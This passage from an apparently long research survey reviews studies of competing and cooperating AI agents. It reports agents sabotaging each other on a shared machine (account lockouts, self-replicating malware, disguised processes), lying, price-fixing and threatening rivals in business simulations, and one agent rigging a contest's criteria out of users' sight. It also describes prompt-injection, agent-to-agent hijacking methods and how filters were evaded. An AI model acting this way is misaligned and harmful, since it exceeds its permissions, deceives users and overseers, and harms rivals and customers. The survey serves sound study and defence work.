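The models couldn't normally see their opponents' code. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave three models a read-only copy of the program their opponent had used in the previous round. The table shows how often each model opened that code and how many rounds it won.

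| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code (%) | Rounds won (%) | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8 | 74.6 | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 53.2 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9 | 22.7 | −5.5 |

This game is identified as Core War in the paper's main text but as Halite in an appendix, and Halite fits the other results better. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 442 points above GPT-5 in Core War, enough to win about 93% of their tournaments, whereas GPT-5 was stronger in Halite. Yang and colleagues also write that the three models ranked in the same order when they could read each other's code.

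Reading the opponent's code more often didn't guarantee more wins. But the experiment doesn't show that reading it was useless, because Yang and colleagues don't compare rounds when GPT-5 opened the code with rounds when it didn't. One useful look might be enough to plan several rounds. With only three models, the pattern could also reflect how well each model programs rather than how it used what it read.

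Yang and colleagues also tested models against fixed opponents, which were human-written programs ranked from weakest to strongest. Each model had seven rounds to beat a program and move on to the next. In the best of five attempts, GPT-5 mini got as far as the 57th of 58 programs in the robot battle and the 260th of 264 in Core War. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in CodeClash and in the Palisade study, so the win rates and the trouble with logs describe the models of 2025.

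### Programs that read each other's code

The models in CodeClash could read an opponent's program only between rounds. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also let the programs read each other during play, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. They first tested whether language models could understand such code, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string.

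They then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs for two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost two points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's colour. After each of ten matches, the agents saw their opponent's code and rewrote their own. Some had instructions simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

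GPT-4o classified the resulting programs. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness in the opponent's program, and only they regularly used feints (code written mainly to mislead the opponent). The cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures. Despite their instructions, the deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents.

The exploitation that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe is strategic. In one case, an agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's likely reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result. A feint can be closer to an implementation attack if it works only because the opponent's program looks for certain text in the code it reads. EarlyBirdMimicBot fooled the clones' check in the Darwin Game in a similar way. GPT-4o classified each program by what it seemed designed to do, partly from the agent's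 own description of its plan, so the counts don't show how often feints succeeded.

After the first match, the programs also relied less on reading their opponents' code during play, because the agents had already seen their opponents' previous programs and could prepare for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents dropped much of the code that inspected opponents and settled on simple rules that responded to the opponent's past moves.

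### Reconstructing a hidden program

An agent that can't read its opponent's code may still be able to work out what the code does. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RevengeBench* with 75 programs that language models had written for CodeClash, 15 from each of five arenas. They left out the Core War arena because they had no good way to compare moves in it. In each of five rounds, a model watched the hidden program play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. It then wrote a program meant to make the same decisions as the hidden one.

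The researchers scored the copy by how far its moves were from the original's in the same situations. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a much smaller error than folding. If $D_0$ is the average distance for a simple starting program and $D_{\min}$ is the distance for the model's best copy, the score is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

A model that reduced the distance from 0.50 to 0.14 would score 72%. Rahmani and colleagues tested twelve models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The twelve scored between 34% and 72%. These scores may be slightly too high, because they use the best of five rounds and some copies got worse before they got better.

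Writing special opponents helped the models only a little. Of the four models that Rahmani and colleagues tested with and without them, DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by an average distance of 0.052, and GPT-5 improved by 0.013. The other two hardly changed on average. The models learned most of what they could just from watching the program play ordinary opponents.

Rahmani and colleagues tested whether the reconstructions were useful in competition by giving each model its own reconstruction and asking it to write a program to beat the original. The reconstructions gave a measurable advantage, especially to weaker models that otherwise struggled to write an effective program. This suggests that keeping code private, as CodeClash and most tournaments do, gives only partial protection once an opponent has watched enough games.

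The models in this study were countering a strategy, not attacking software. A reconstruction can show that a snake prefers vertical moves when two moves look equally good, and an opponent can plan around that. But it copies only the program's decisions, so it won't show how much memory the original uses or which input would crash it. Rahmani and colleagues had also removed programs that didn't run properly, which eliminated some of the faults that an implementation attack would need.

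## AI agents that sabotage each other on shared machines

A language model that can run commands on a rival's computer can stop the rival's software instead of working out the rival's strategy. The models in CodeClash couldn't do this because each worked in its own container. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment with several agents on one machine whose goals couldn't all be met.

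### Three agents and one backend

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to migrate the same backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server, from the programming language Python, but each had a different target language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* gives the languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three agents could reach. The agents didn't know about each other at the start, and they had up to four hours. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

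An agent that installed its Rust version could soon find it replaced by a TypeScript version. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. Some disabled the accounts that other agents used on the shared machine. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and stopped any they found. Others planted harmful code that looked as if it belonged to another agent. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware that grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

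The agents also hid from each other's scripts. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave its own script a harmless-looking name to avoid detection.

The disguised backend is an implementation attack in the strict sense, because it works only if the rival's script trusts what a program reports about itself. EarlyBirdMimicBot fooled the clones' check in the Darwin Game in much the same way. Disabling an account is a different kind of attack, because it would stop any agent that needs an account on that machine, however well its software was written. It is closer to editing the stored position in a chess match, since both depend on access that the player shouldn't have had.

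### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never reached a settlement.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

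Truces began when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these runs, they removed their harmful code, left apologies in the shared files and asked a person to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity but it had behaved badly.

The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended, though. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. These runs also count as truces. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at cooperating and can resort to force faster.

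Even when agents reach a truce, users may not get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The agents settled the conflict peacefully, but they didn't consult the users, who had the right to choose the language.

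### Conflict by design

The experiment can't measure how often agents on a shared machine will come into conflict, because Anthropic chose goals that only one agent could achieve. It tests what agents do once their goals conflict.

The agents also had unusually wide permissions. The copy of Mythos Preview that considered a lockout had root access, or full administrative control of the machine. Without it, disabling anyone's account would have been much harder. Contest organisers limit what each program can change for this reason. Several of the security specialists TechRadar consulted similarly recommended giving each workplace agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Most of them work for companies that sell security products or services, but their advice fits this case well.

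One of these specialists, Jacob Krell, suggested that an attacker might not need to take over an agent, because changing the shared machine in a way that looks hostile could be enough to make the agent retaliate. This is plausible, given how quickly the agents assumed bad intentions, but the experiment didn't test it. Krell also complained that the agents didn't report what they had done. That is true of some runs at most, since in others the agents confessed in writing and asked for help.

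Anthropic compared different models but doesn't report comparing different levels of permission, so we can't tell how much of the sabotage narrower permissions would have prevented. It also doesn't report any runs that mixed models. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the shared code the same name. If one copy becomes suspicious when it finds an overwritten backend, the others probably will too, and each retaliation then seems to confirm the suspicion. Agents from different developers might behave quite differently.

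Still, nobody had asked for sabotage or offered a reward for it. These agents had an ordinary programming task and used sabotage to finish it, whereas the person who wrote MeasureBot for the Darwin Game designed its attack to win a tournament.

Agents sometimes cause damage while pursuing a task even when they have no rival. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety, describes a test based on real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper permission. The researchers cut each session off just before that point and let several models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its damage tended to reach further, for example to a shared database instead of local files. Such actions occurred in only 1–2% of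 sessions, but they suggest that some of the sabotage between agents came from a general willingness to override obstacles, including other agents. They also make it harder to treat Mythos 5's many truces as a sign of general caution.

Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. It doesn't describe that behaviour, so it's unclear whether the agents involved attacked each other or only undid each other's work.

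### A jammed queue

Agents can also block each other's work even when they are not in conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

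Each agent had a sensible reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents compete for places, and each agent's share of the places equals its share of the requests. If agent $i$ makes $r_i$ requests a second, its share is

$$\frac{r_i}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{10}}.$$

When all ten agents ask once a second, each gets 10%. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second gets $30/39$, or about 77%. Once all ten switch, each is back to 10%, but the system handles 300 requests a second instead of 10. If handling requests uses up capacity that the jobs need, every agent ends up worse off.

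This would look much like sabotage to an agent that couldn't run its jobs, but no agent was trying to harm another. In the migration experiment, by contrast, the agents' written reasoning and their efforts to hide their scripts make the intent clear. The two problems also need different remedies, since limiting how often each agent could make requests would have protected the queue but wouldn't have kept anyone's account open. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on common rules, although it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

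### Competing vending machines

Neither experiment trained the models, so they don't show whether training agents to compete makes them more likely to attack rivals. The closest public evidence comes from business simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and tries to end with as much money as possible.

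In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. They are told to maximise their profits relative to their competitors' and warned that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after a year.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this training unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so the company left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the two models' behaviour. The balances in the table come from the system card, and "Max" and "High" are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

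| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance at Max effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance at High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Money sent to fraudulent wholesalers | Much less | About 30 times as much |
| Prices negotiated with suppliers | About half as high | About twice as high |
| Lying and attempts to control rivals | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |

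The new model was more honest and much worse at business. Anthropic attributes both changes to the missing training, which is quite plausible for the losses to scammers and the poor negotiating. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are separate releases that may differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in this training, and the system card's account of the change doesn't include such a test.

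The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole fall in profits either. Opus 4.8's balance was 73% lower than Opus 4.7's at Max effort but only 27% lower at High. Andon Labs suspects that the model reasoned at such length at Max that it kept running out of space for its history. It compressed that history more than twice as often as at High, so it may have forgotten more.

Price-fixing also continued after the change. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed with competitors to raise prices, increased the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and noted that the collusion was holding. It often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. When it refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed worried about punishment.

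Models can collude without any threat of shutdown. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

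### The behaviour returns

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, and some of the earlier conduct came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock to control the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

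Five runs is a small sample. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But each of its emails was more than twice as likely as one from Opus 4.8 to be an attempt to coordinate, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference. Anthropic reports the same findings without linking them to any change in training.

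Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the model that made peace in 98% of the migration runs. In both settings, the model approached its rivals and proposed an agreement, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. This was useful when three agents were wrecking one backend, but it harmed customers when the agents were supposed to compete on price. Training a model to avoid all deals with rivals might therefore prevent truces as well as cartels.

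Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine. This may be partly because a competitor that stays out of a cartel can undercut its prices.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was more successful but no more honest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it set a Vending-Bench record while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be accurate because the audit covers a much wider range of situations, but a good average score on it is a poor predictor of how a model behaves when its instructions reward beating others.

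### Lying to a rival and attacking its software

Lying to a competitor and disabling its account are both hostile, but evidence that an agent does one isn't necessarily evidence that it would do the other. Agents in the Arena interact only through emails, trades and prices. They can't open a rival's files or stop its programs, so the simulation can't test whether they would.

Most of what the agents do is strategy, even where it would be illegal in real life. A false claim about a cheaper supplier can work on any buyer or seller who believes it, whatever software they use. The scams that cost Opus 4.8 so much are a partial exception. They also rely on ordinary messages, but Opus 4.7 lost far less to them, so they exploit a weakness in Opus 4.8 that a closely related model mostly lacks.

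We therefore don't yet know whether competitive training leads to sabotage. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them on competitive business tasks, and running both through the migration experiment. The existing results don't allow that comparison because Anthropic doesn't describe migration results for Opus 4.7, the model with the suspect training.

The way agents treat simulations complicates any such test. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but then pursued it as "market stabilization" that would give it plausible deniability. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model that behaves badly because it believes nothing is at stake might behave better on a real company's server, or it might mistake that server for another simulation.

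### What different kinds of training could reward

Developers have strong reasons to train agents in groups, since large tasks often need many agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), William Anderson argues that every form of group training has its own hazard. The table separates Anderson's predictions from the evidence for them.

| Training | Predicted problem | Evidence so far |
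|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with agents working for a shared goal or a coordinator | Agents defer to the group, collude, and communicate in ways people can't follow | OpenAI's explanation of one incident, for deference only |
| Relative performance, with rewards based on each agent's contribution | Free-riding, false claims of credit, and hiding work from teammates | None, only reasoning about incentives |
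| Competitive, with agents trying to beat each other | Conflict, exploitation, and resistance to correction | Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7, for dishonesty only |

The incident in the first row took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, when a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared methods through a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that an important reason the agents deferred to each other was their training as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent. Anderson acknowledges that the claims about this incident are somewhat speculative, partly because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse. Anderson also assumes, without confirmation, that Anthropic trains subagents similarly.

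The argument about relative performance has no incident behind it, but its logic is easy to check. Suppose each of $n$ agents earns its own result minus the average result of the others. If an agent gives up $c$ points of its own to reduce one rival's result by $h$, its reward changes by

$$\frac{h}{n-1} - c.$$

If an agent is rewarded for its result minus its rivals' average, giving up 1 point to reduce a rival's result by 3 gains it 2 points when it has only one rival. With five rivals, it loses 0.4 points because their average falls by only 0.6. An agent rewarded only for its own result loses by doing this unless the damage also removes an obstacle, as it did in the fight over the backend. The Arena's instructions to maximise relative profit create a similar incentive, although they apply during a test and are not rewards in training.

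Competitive training has the best evidence of the three, but Anderson slightly overstates that evidence by writing that the bad behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs still found price-fixing and threats in Opus 4.8. It is conjecture that agents trained to resist exploitation will also try to keep their goals and resist correction by people. Developers will probably have to train agents this way and find out, because an agent that sends thousands of dollars to scammers isn't much use in business. Anthropic is already working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

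Anderson also warns against relying on a second model to penalise bad behaviour during training. If that behaviour still leads to high rewards, agents may learn to hide it rather than stop. Fable 5's behaviour hints at this, since it was willing to collude and lie but refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easiest to detect rather than what does the most harm, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

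Anderson expects more aggressive training to make agents overeager, so that even a small mistake in their instructions could set off a conflict like the one over the backend. The migration experiment is weak support for this, because the agents' goals were incompatible and Anthropic didn't vary the training. The differences between models are also partly evidence against it. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated the most, while Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, though sometimes only after locking the other agents out.

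## Messages that hijack another AI agent

The agents that fought over the backend could sabotage each other because they shared a machine. An agent that can only send messages may still be able to take control of a rival, because a language model receives its instructions in the same stream of text as everything else it reads.

### Commands and data in one stream

A chess program expects a move in a fixed format and can reject anything else, but a language model has no such format. Its operator's instructions, its user's request, a web page and a message from another agent all reach it as tokens, the fragments of text it processes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues argue that this leaves the model with no sure way to tell instructions from data, so developers can't patch prompt injection as they would an ordinary software fault. The memory in Core War also doesn't distinguish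 instructions from data.

Developers can label the parts of the input and train a model to give its operator's words priority. This training makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Whether a rival's message acts as a command therefore depends on how the receiving agent was built.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tests prompt injection separately from other kinds of manipulation, in a simulated market where restaurants' agents sell to customers' agents. Some restaurants claim awards they never won, and some try to frighten customers away from competitors. Others use prompt injection, including text that poses as a system instruction to choose them.

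Of these tactics, only the fake system instruction is clearly an implementation attack. It gives the buyer no reason to comply and works only if the buyer's software treats the seller's words as its operator's. An invented award is false information, which can mislead any buyer who can't check it. Frightening the buyer is persuasion, which offers a reason, even if it's a bad one.

The categories overlap in practice. For example, the market's stronger injection also makes false claims about competitors. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a buyer that treats everything the seller writes as a claim by the seller. That buyer might still believe the claim about the award, but it would have no reason to obey the command.

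Fraud and hijacking also need different remedies. In the simulated market of *BazaarBench* (2026), 20 of the 100 agents have instructions to get money from others, for example by listing items they don't own. A platform can block some of those listings by checking the seller's inventory, but that check wouldn't stop a buyer from obeying instructions in a genuine listing.

### Injections that copy themselves

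In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an injection could spread from agent to agent. They built chains in which one agent read an outside document and the others planned, summarised or edited. The document contained instructions to drop the agent's task, do something harmful and pass the same instructions on. For comparison, they also tested a version that didn't copy itself.

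When each agent saw only messages from the agents before it, the version without copying struggled to get past the second agent. The self-copying version could get further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared a full message history. But when agents with a shared history had to cooperate to steal data, the version without copying did better in the longer chains, probably because copying was one more step each agent could get wrong.

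The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored it. Attacks on GPT-3.5 usually failed for other reasons, such as the model copying the text incompletely or doing nothing, so being worse at following instructions accidentally gave it some protection.

In a second experiment, agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs, and one of them started out infected. Suppose every conversation with an infected agent passes the infection on. An agent then stays clean only if its partner is clean too, so if $u_t$ is the share of clean agents after $t$ turns,

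$$u_{t+1} \approx u_t^2.$$

If every conversation with an infected agent passed the infection on, the uninfected share of a 10-agent town would fall from 0.9 to about 0.03 after five turns. In a 50-agent town, it would fall from 0.98 to below 0.01 after eight. Lee and Tiwari's towns were fully infected after an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 10.7 turns with 50, so most conversations must have passed the infection on. The larger towns took only a little over twice as long, despite having five times as many agents.

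This spread also depended on the injected text manipulating how important the model rated it. The agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by that rating, and without the manipulation the infection soon died out. The first agent started with its original instructions already overwritten, so the experiment did not test the initial break-in.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much better at resisting injections. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas and behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson adds that this finding might partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

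### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of working agents. The agents ran on separate virtual machines and had email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and a command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added instructions disguised as holidays with special customs. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members.

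Ash also sent the link to another agent, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This gave the attacker a way to reach a second agent, though not necessarily to control it. The attacker used persuasion to get the link into Ash's memory, and injection to turn later edits to the document into commands.

An agent refused every attempt to make it spread or obey instructions hidden in encoded text, images or fake settings, including more than 14 variations of one approach. In these cases, a plausible story worked better than hiding the instructions.

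Another attack exploited a faulty identity check. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner in a channel they had already used, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. In a new private channel, Ash didn't check the ID and deleted its own memory files on the impostor's orders. Ordinary software could compare the ID every time, so this fault is much easier to fix than the model's confusion of instructions with data.

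Agents also used their shared channel to defend themselves. One warned another that a researcher's requests for files looked like manipulation, and the second agent promised to stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this promise in the second agent's memory, so it may not have kept its promise later.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. The setup also went against the agent software's advice not to let untrusted people contact agents directly. The attackers were people, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents would attack each other this way on their own.

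### One agent recruits another

A case published in August 2026 concerned the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents, and involved two agents with different powers. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) gives the account of Pillar Security, the company that found the problem.

One agent in the repository sorted code changes proposed by the public and could comment on them. A more powerful agent acted only on comments from trusted contributors, but the sorting agent posted from a trusted account. A stranger could therefore hide instructions in a proposed change to make the sorting agent write a comment that triggered the more powerful agent.

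The sorting agent followed a prompt injection, but the more powerful agent failed because its software checked which account had posted the comment, not where the text came from. The software treated comments from that account as instructions, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have obeyed.

Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. The fault was in the production system, but the attack took place in a test copy. The first step was known to work because someone else had already made the real sorting agent post text of their choosing. In the copy, the more powerful agent had wider command-line access than its settings seemed to allow, and an attacker could have used that access to forge signs that a harmful change had passed review.

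Google declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to accept the change. It did credit the report and, in a reply that Lisichkin quotes, said it had taken action to harden the repository. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), Google also deleted the vulnerable workflows. Within days of the original discovery, though, the project had added another pair of agents with the same flaw. One read reports from the public and could trigger the other, which wrote code.

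### Negotiators that inject instructions

In the Google case, a person attacked agents that were supposed to work together. Very few published studies test injections between agents that compete. In the largest, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that bargained with each other over a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents reached more deals, as theories of human negotiation predict. Prompt injection was one of the few effective strategies that those theories couldn't explain.

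Every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and entrants had five days to try out their instructions before the final round. They could design an injection for the one model they would face, much as entrants in the Darwin Game studied published code. The contest is evidence that people will use injection to win and that it can work. It doesn't show that the same injections would work against another model, or that agents trained to negotiate would discover injections on their own.

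### One liar among four

A model that never obeys a rival's text could still believe it. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted "scouts" sent it reports, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could work out whom to distrust by comparing overlapping reports, for example when one scout called a road fast and two others called it slow.

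As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Every model received the same lies, so much of the damage came from how each one handled contradictions. This blurs the distinction between false information and implementation attacks. A lie that nobody can check would fool any model, but when two other sources contradict it, it mainly fools models that don't keep track of the contradictions.

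Making agents more suspicious isn't enough, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong one, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so greater distrust alone doesn't explain its results.

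### Filtering out hostile text

The simplest defence against injection is a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. Developers have usually tested filters on fixed collections of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences, including four filters, against attacks that adapt. Its system ranks the injections it has tried by the number of user requests in which each one worked. A language model uses the ranking to generate possible reasons why some attempts failed, then writes a new injection. It gets only six attempts per target, and the only feedback is whether the attack succeeded.

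The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean the text | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request | 2.6 | 6.4 |

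The filters still helped, since the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence. But PIGuard was much less effective against the adaptive attack than its perfect score against the fixed attack suggested. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. An injection can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for text resembling commands can easily miss it. The 54.2% figure is uncertain because few of the test tasks were this open-ended. But an agent that takes assignments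 from other agents constantly relies on outside content to choose its actions.

### Training on attacks

Developers can instead train the model on successful injections, as OpenAI did with those GPT-Red produced. He, Wang and colleagues reported in *PIPETTE* (November 2026) that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

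They then trained two small models on each collection, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by having the model imitate correct behaviour. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of three new attacks hijacked the trained agent, and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%.

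| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks, RL-Hammer's attacks (%) | Ordinary tasks, PISmith's attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, and the two collections of attacks on Llama were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so the finding rests mostly on a single comparison.

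It also doesn't mean that training on attacks made the models easier to hijack than they would have been without it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that He and colleagues chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the unprotected Qwen model. Even the worst of the trained versions resisted stronger attacks on 21 of them.

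He and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording that trick, so the model learns to resist thousands of versions of a few attacks. Another explanation also fits the numbers. The Qwen model that was easier to hijack completed more ordinary tasks, so its training may have made it less cautious.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for variety. It describes each successful injection in terms of techniques it has already seen and gives this description a score $E$ between 0 and 1 for how fully it explains the attack. A successful attack earns an extra reward based on

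$$1 - E,$$

so a reworded old trick earns almost nothing extra and a new technique earns a lot. Agents trained with the full PIPETTE method gave in to attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, and still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. This is a promising result, but nobody has yet shown that it holds against an attacker trained specifically on the finished agents, the test that broke each repaired version of KataGo.

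Training can also teach a model to stop working whenever its input looks suspicious, which defeats the injection but leaves the user's task undone. The PIPETTE results mostly avoid this problem. In the table, imitation gave the Llama model fairly good resistance, but it completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks.

### Checking where an action's details came from

Another kind of defence limits what the model can do if an injection fools it. CaMeL (2025) turns the user's request into a program that records the source of every value, so that it can block values from untrusted sources. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) develops a more flexible version.

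Before an agent starts work, ROPE uses a language model that reads only trusted information, mainly the user's request, to decide which sources may supply each sensitive detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary code then records where each piece of text came from as the agent works. When the agent proposes an action, ROPE allows it only if

$$x_p \in A_p(t) \quad \text{for every sensitive detail } p,$$

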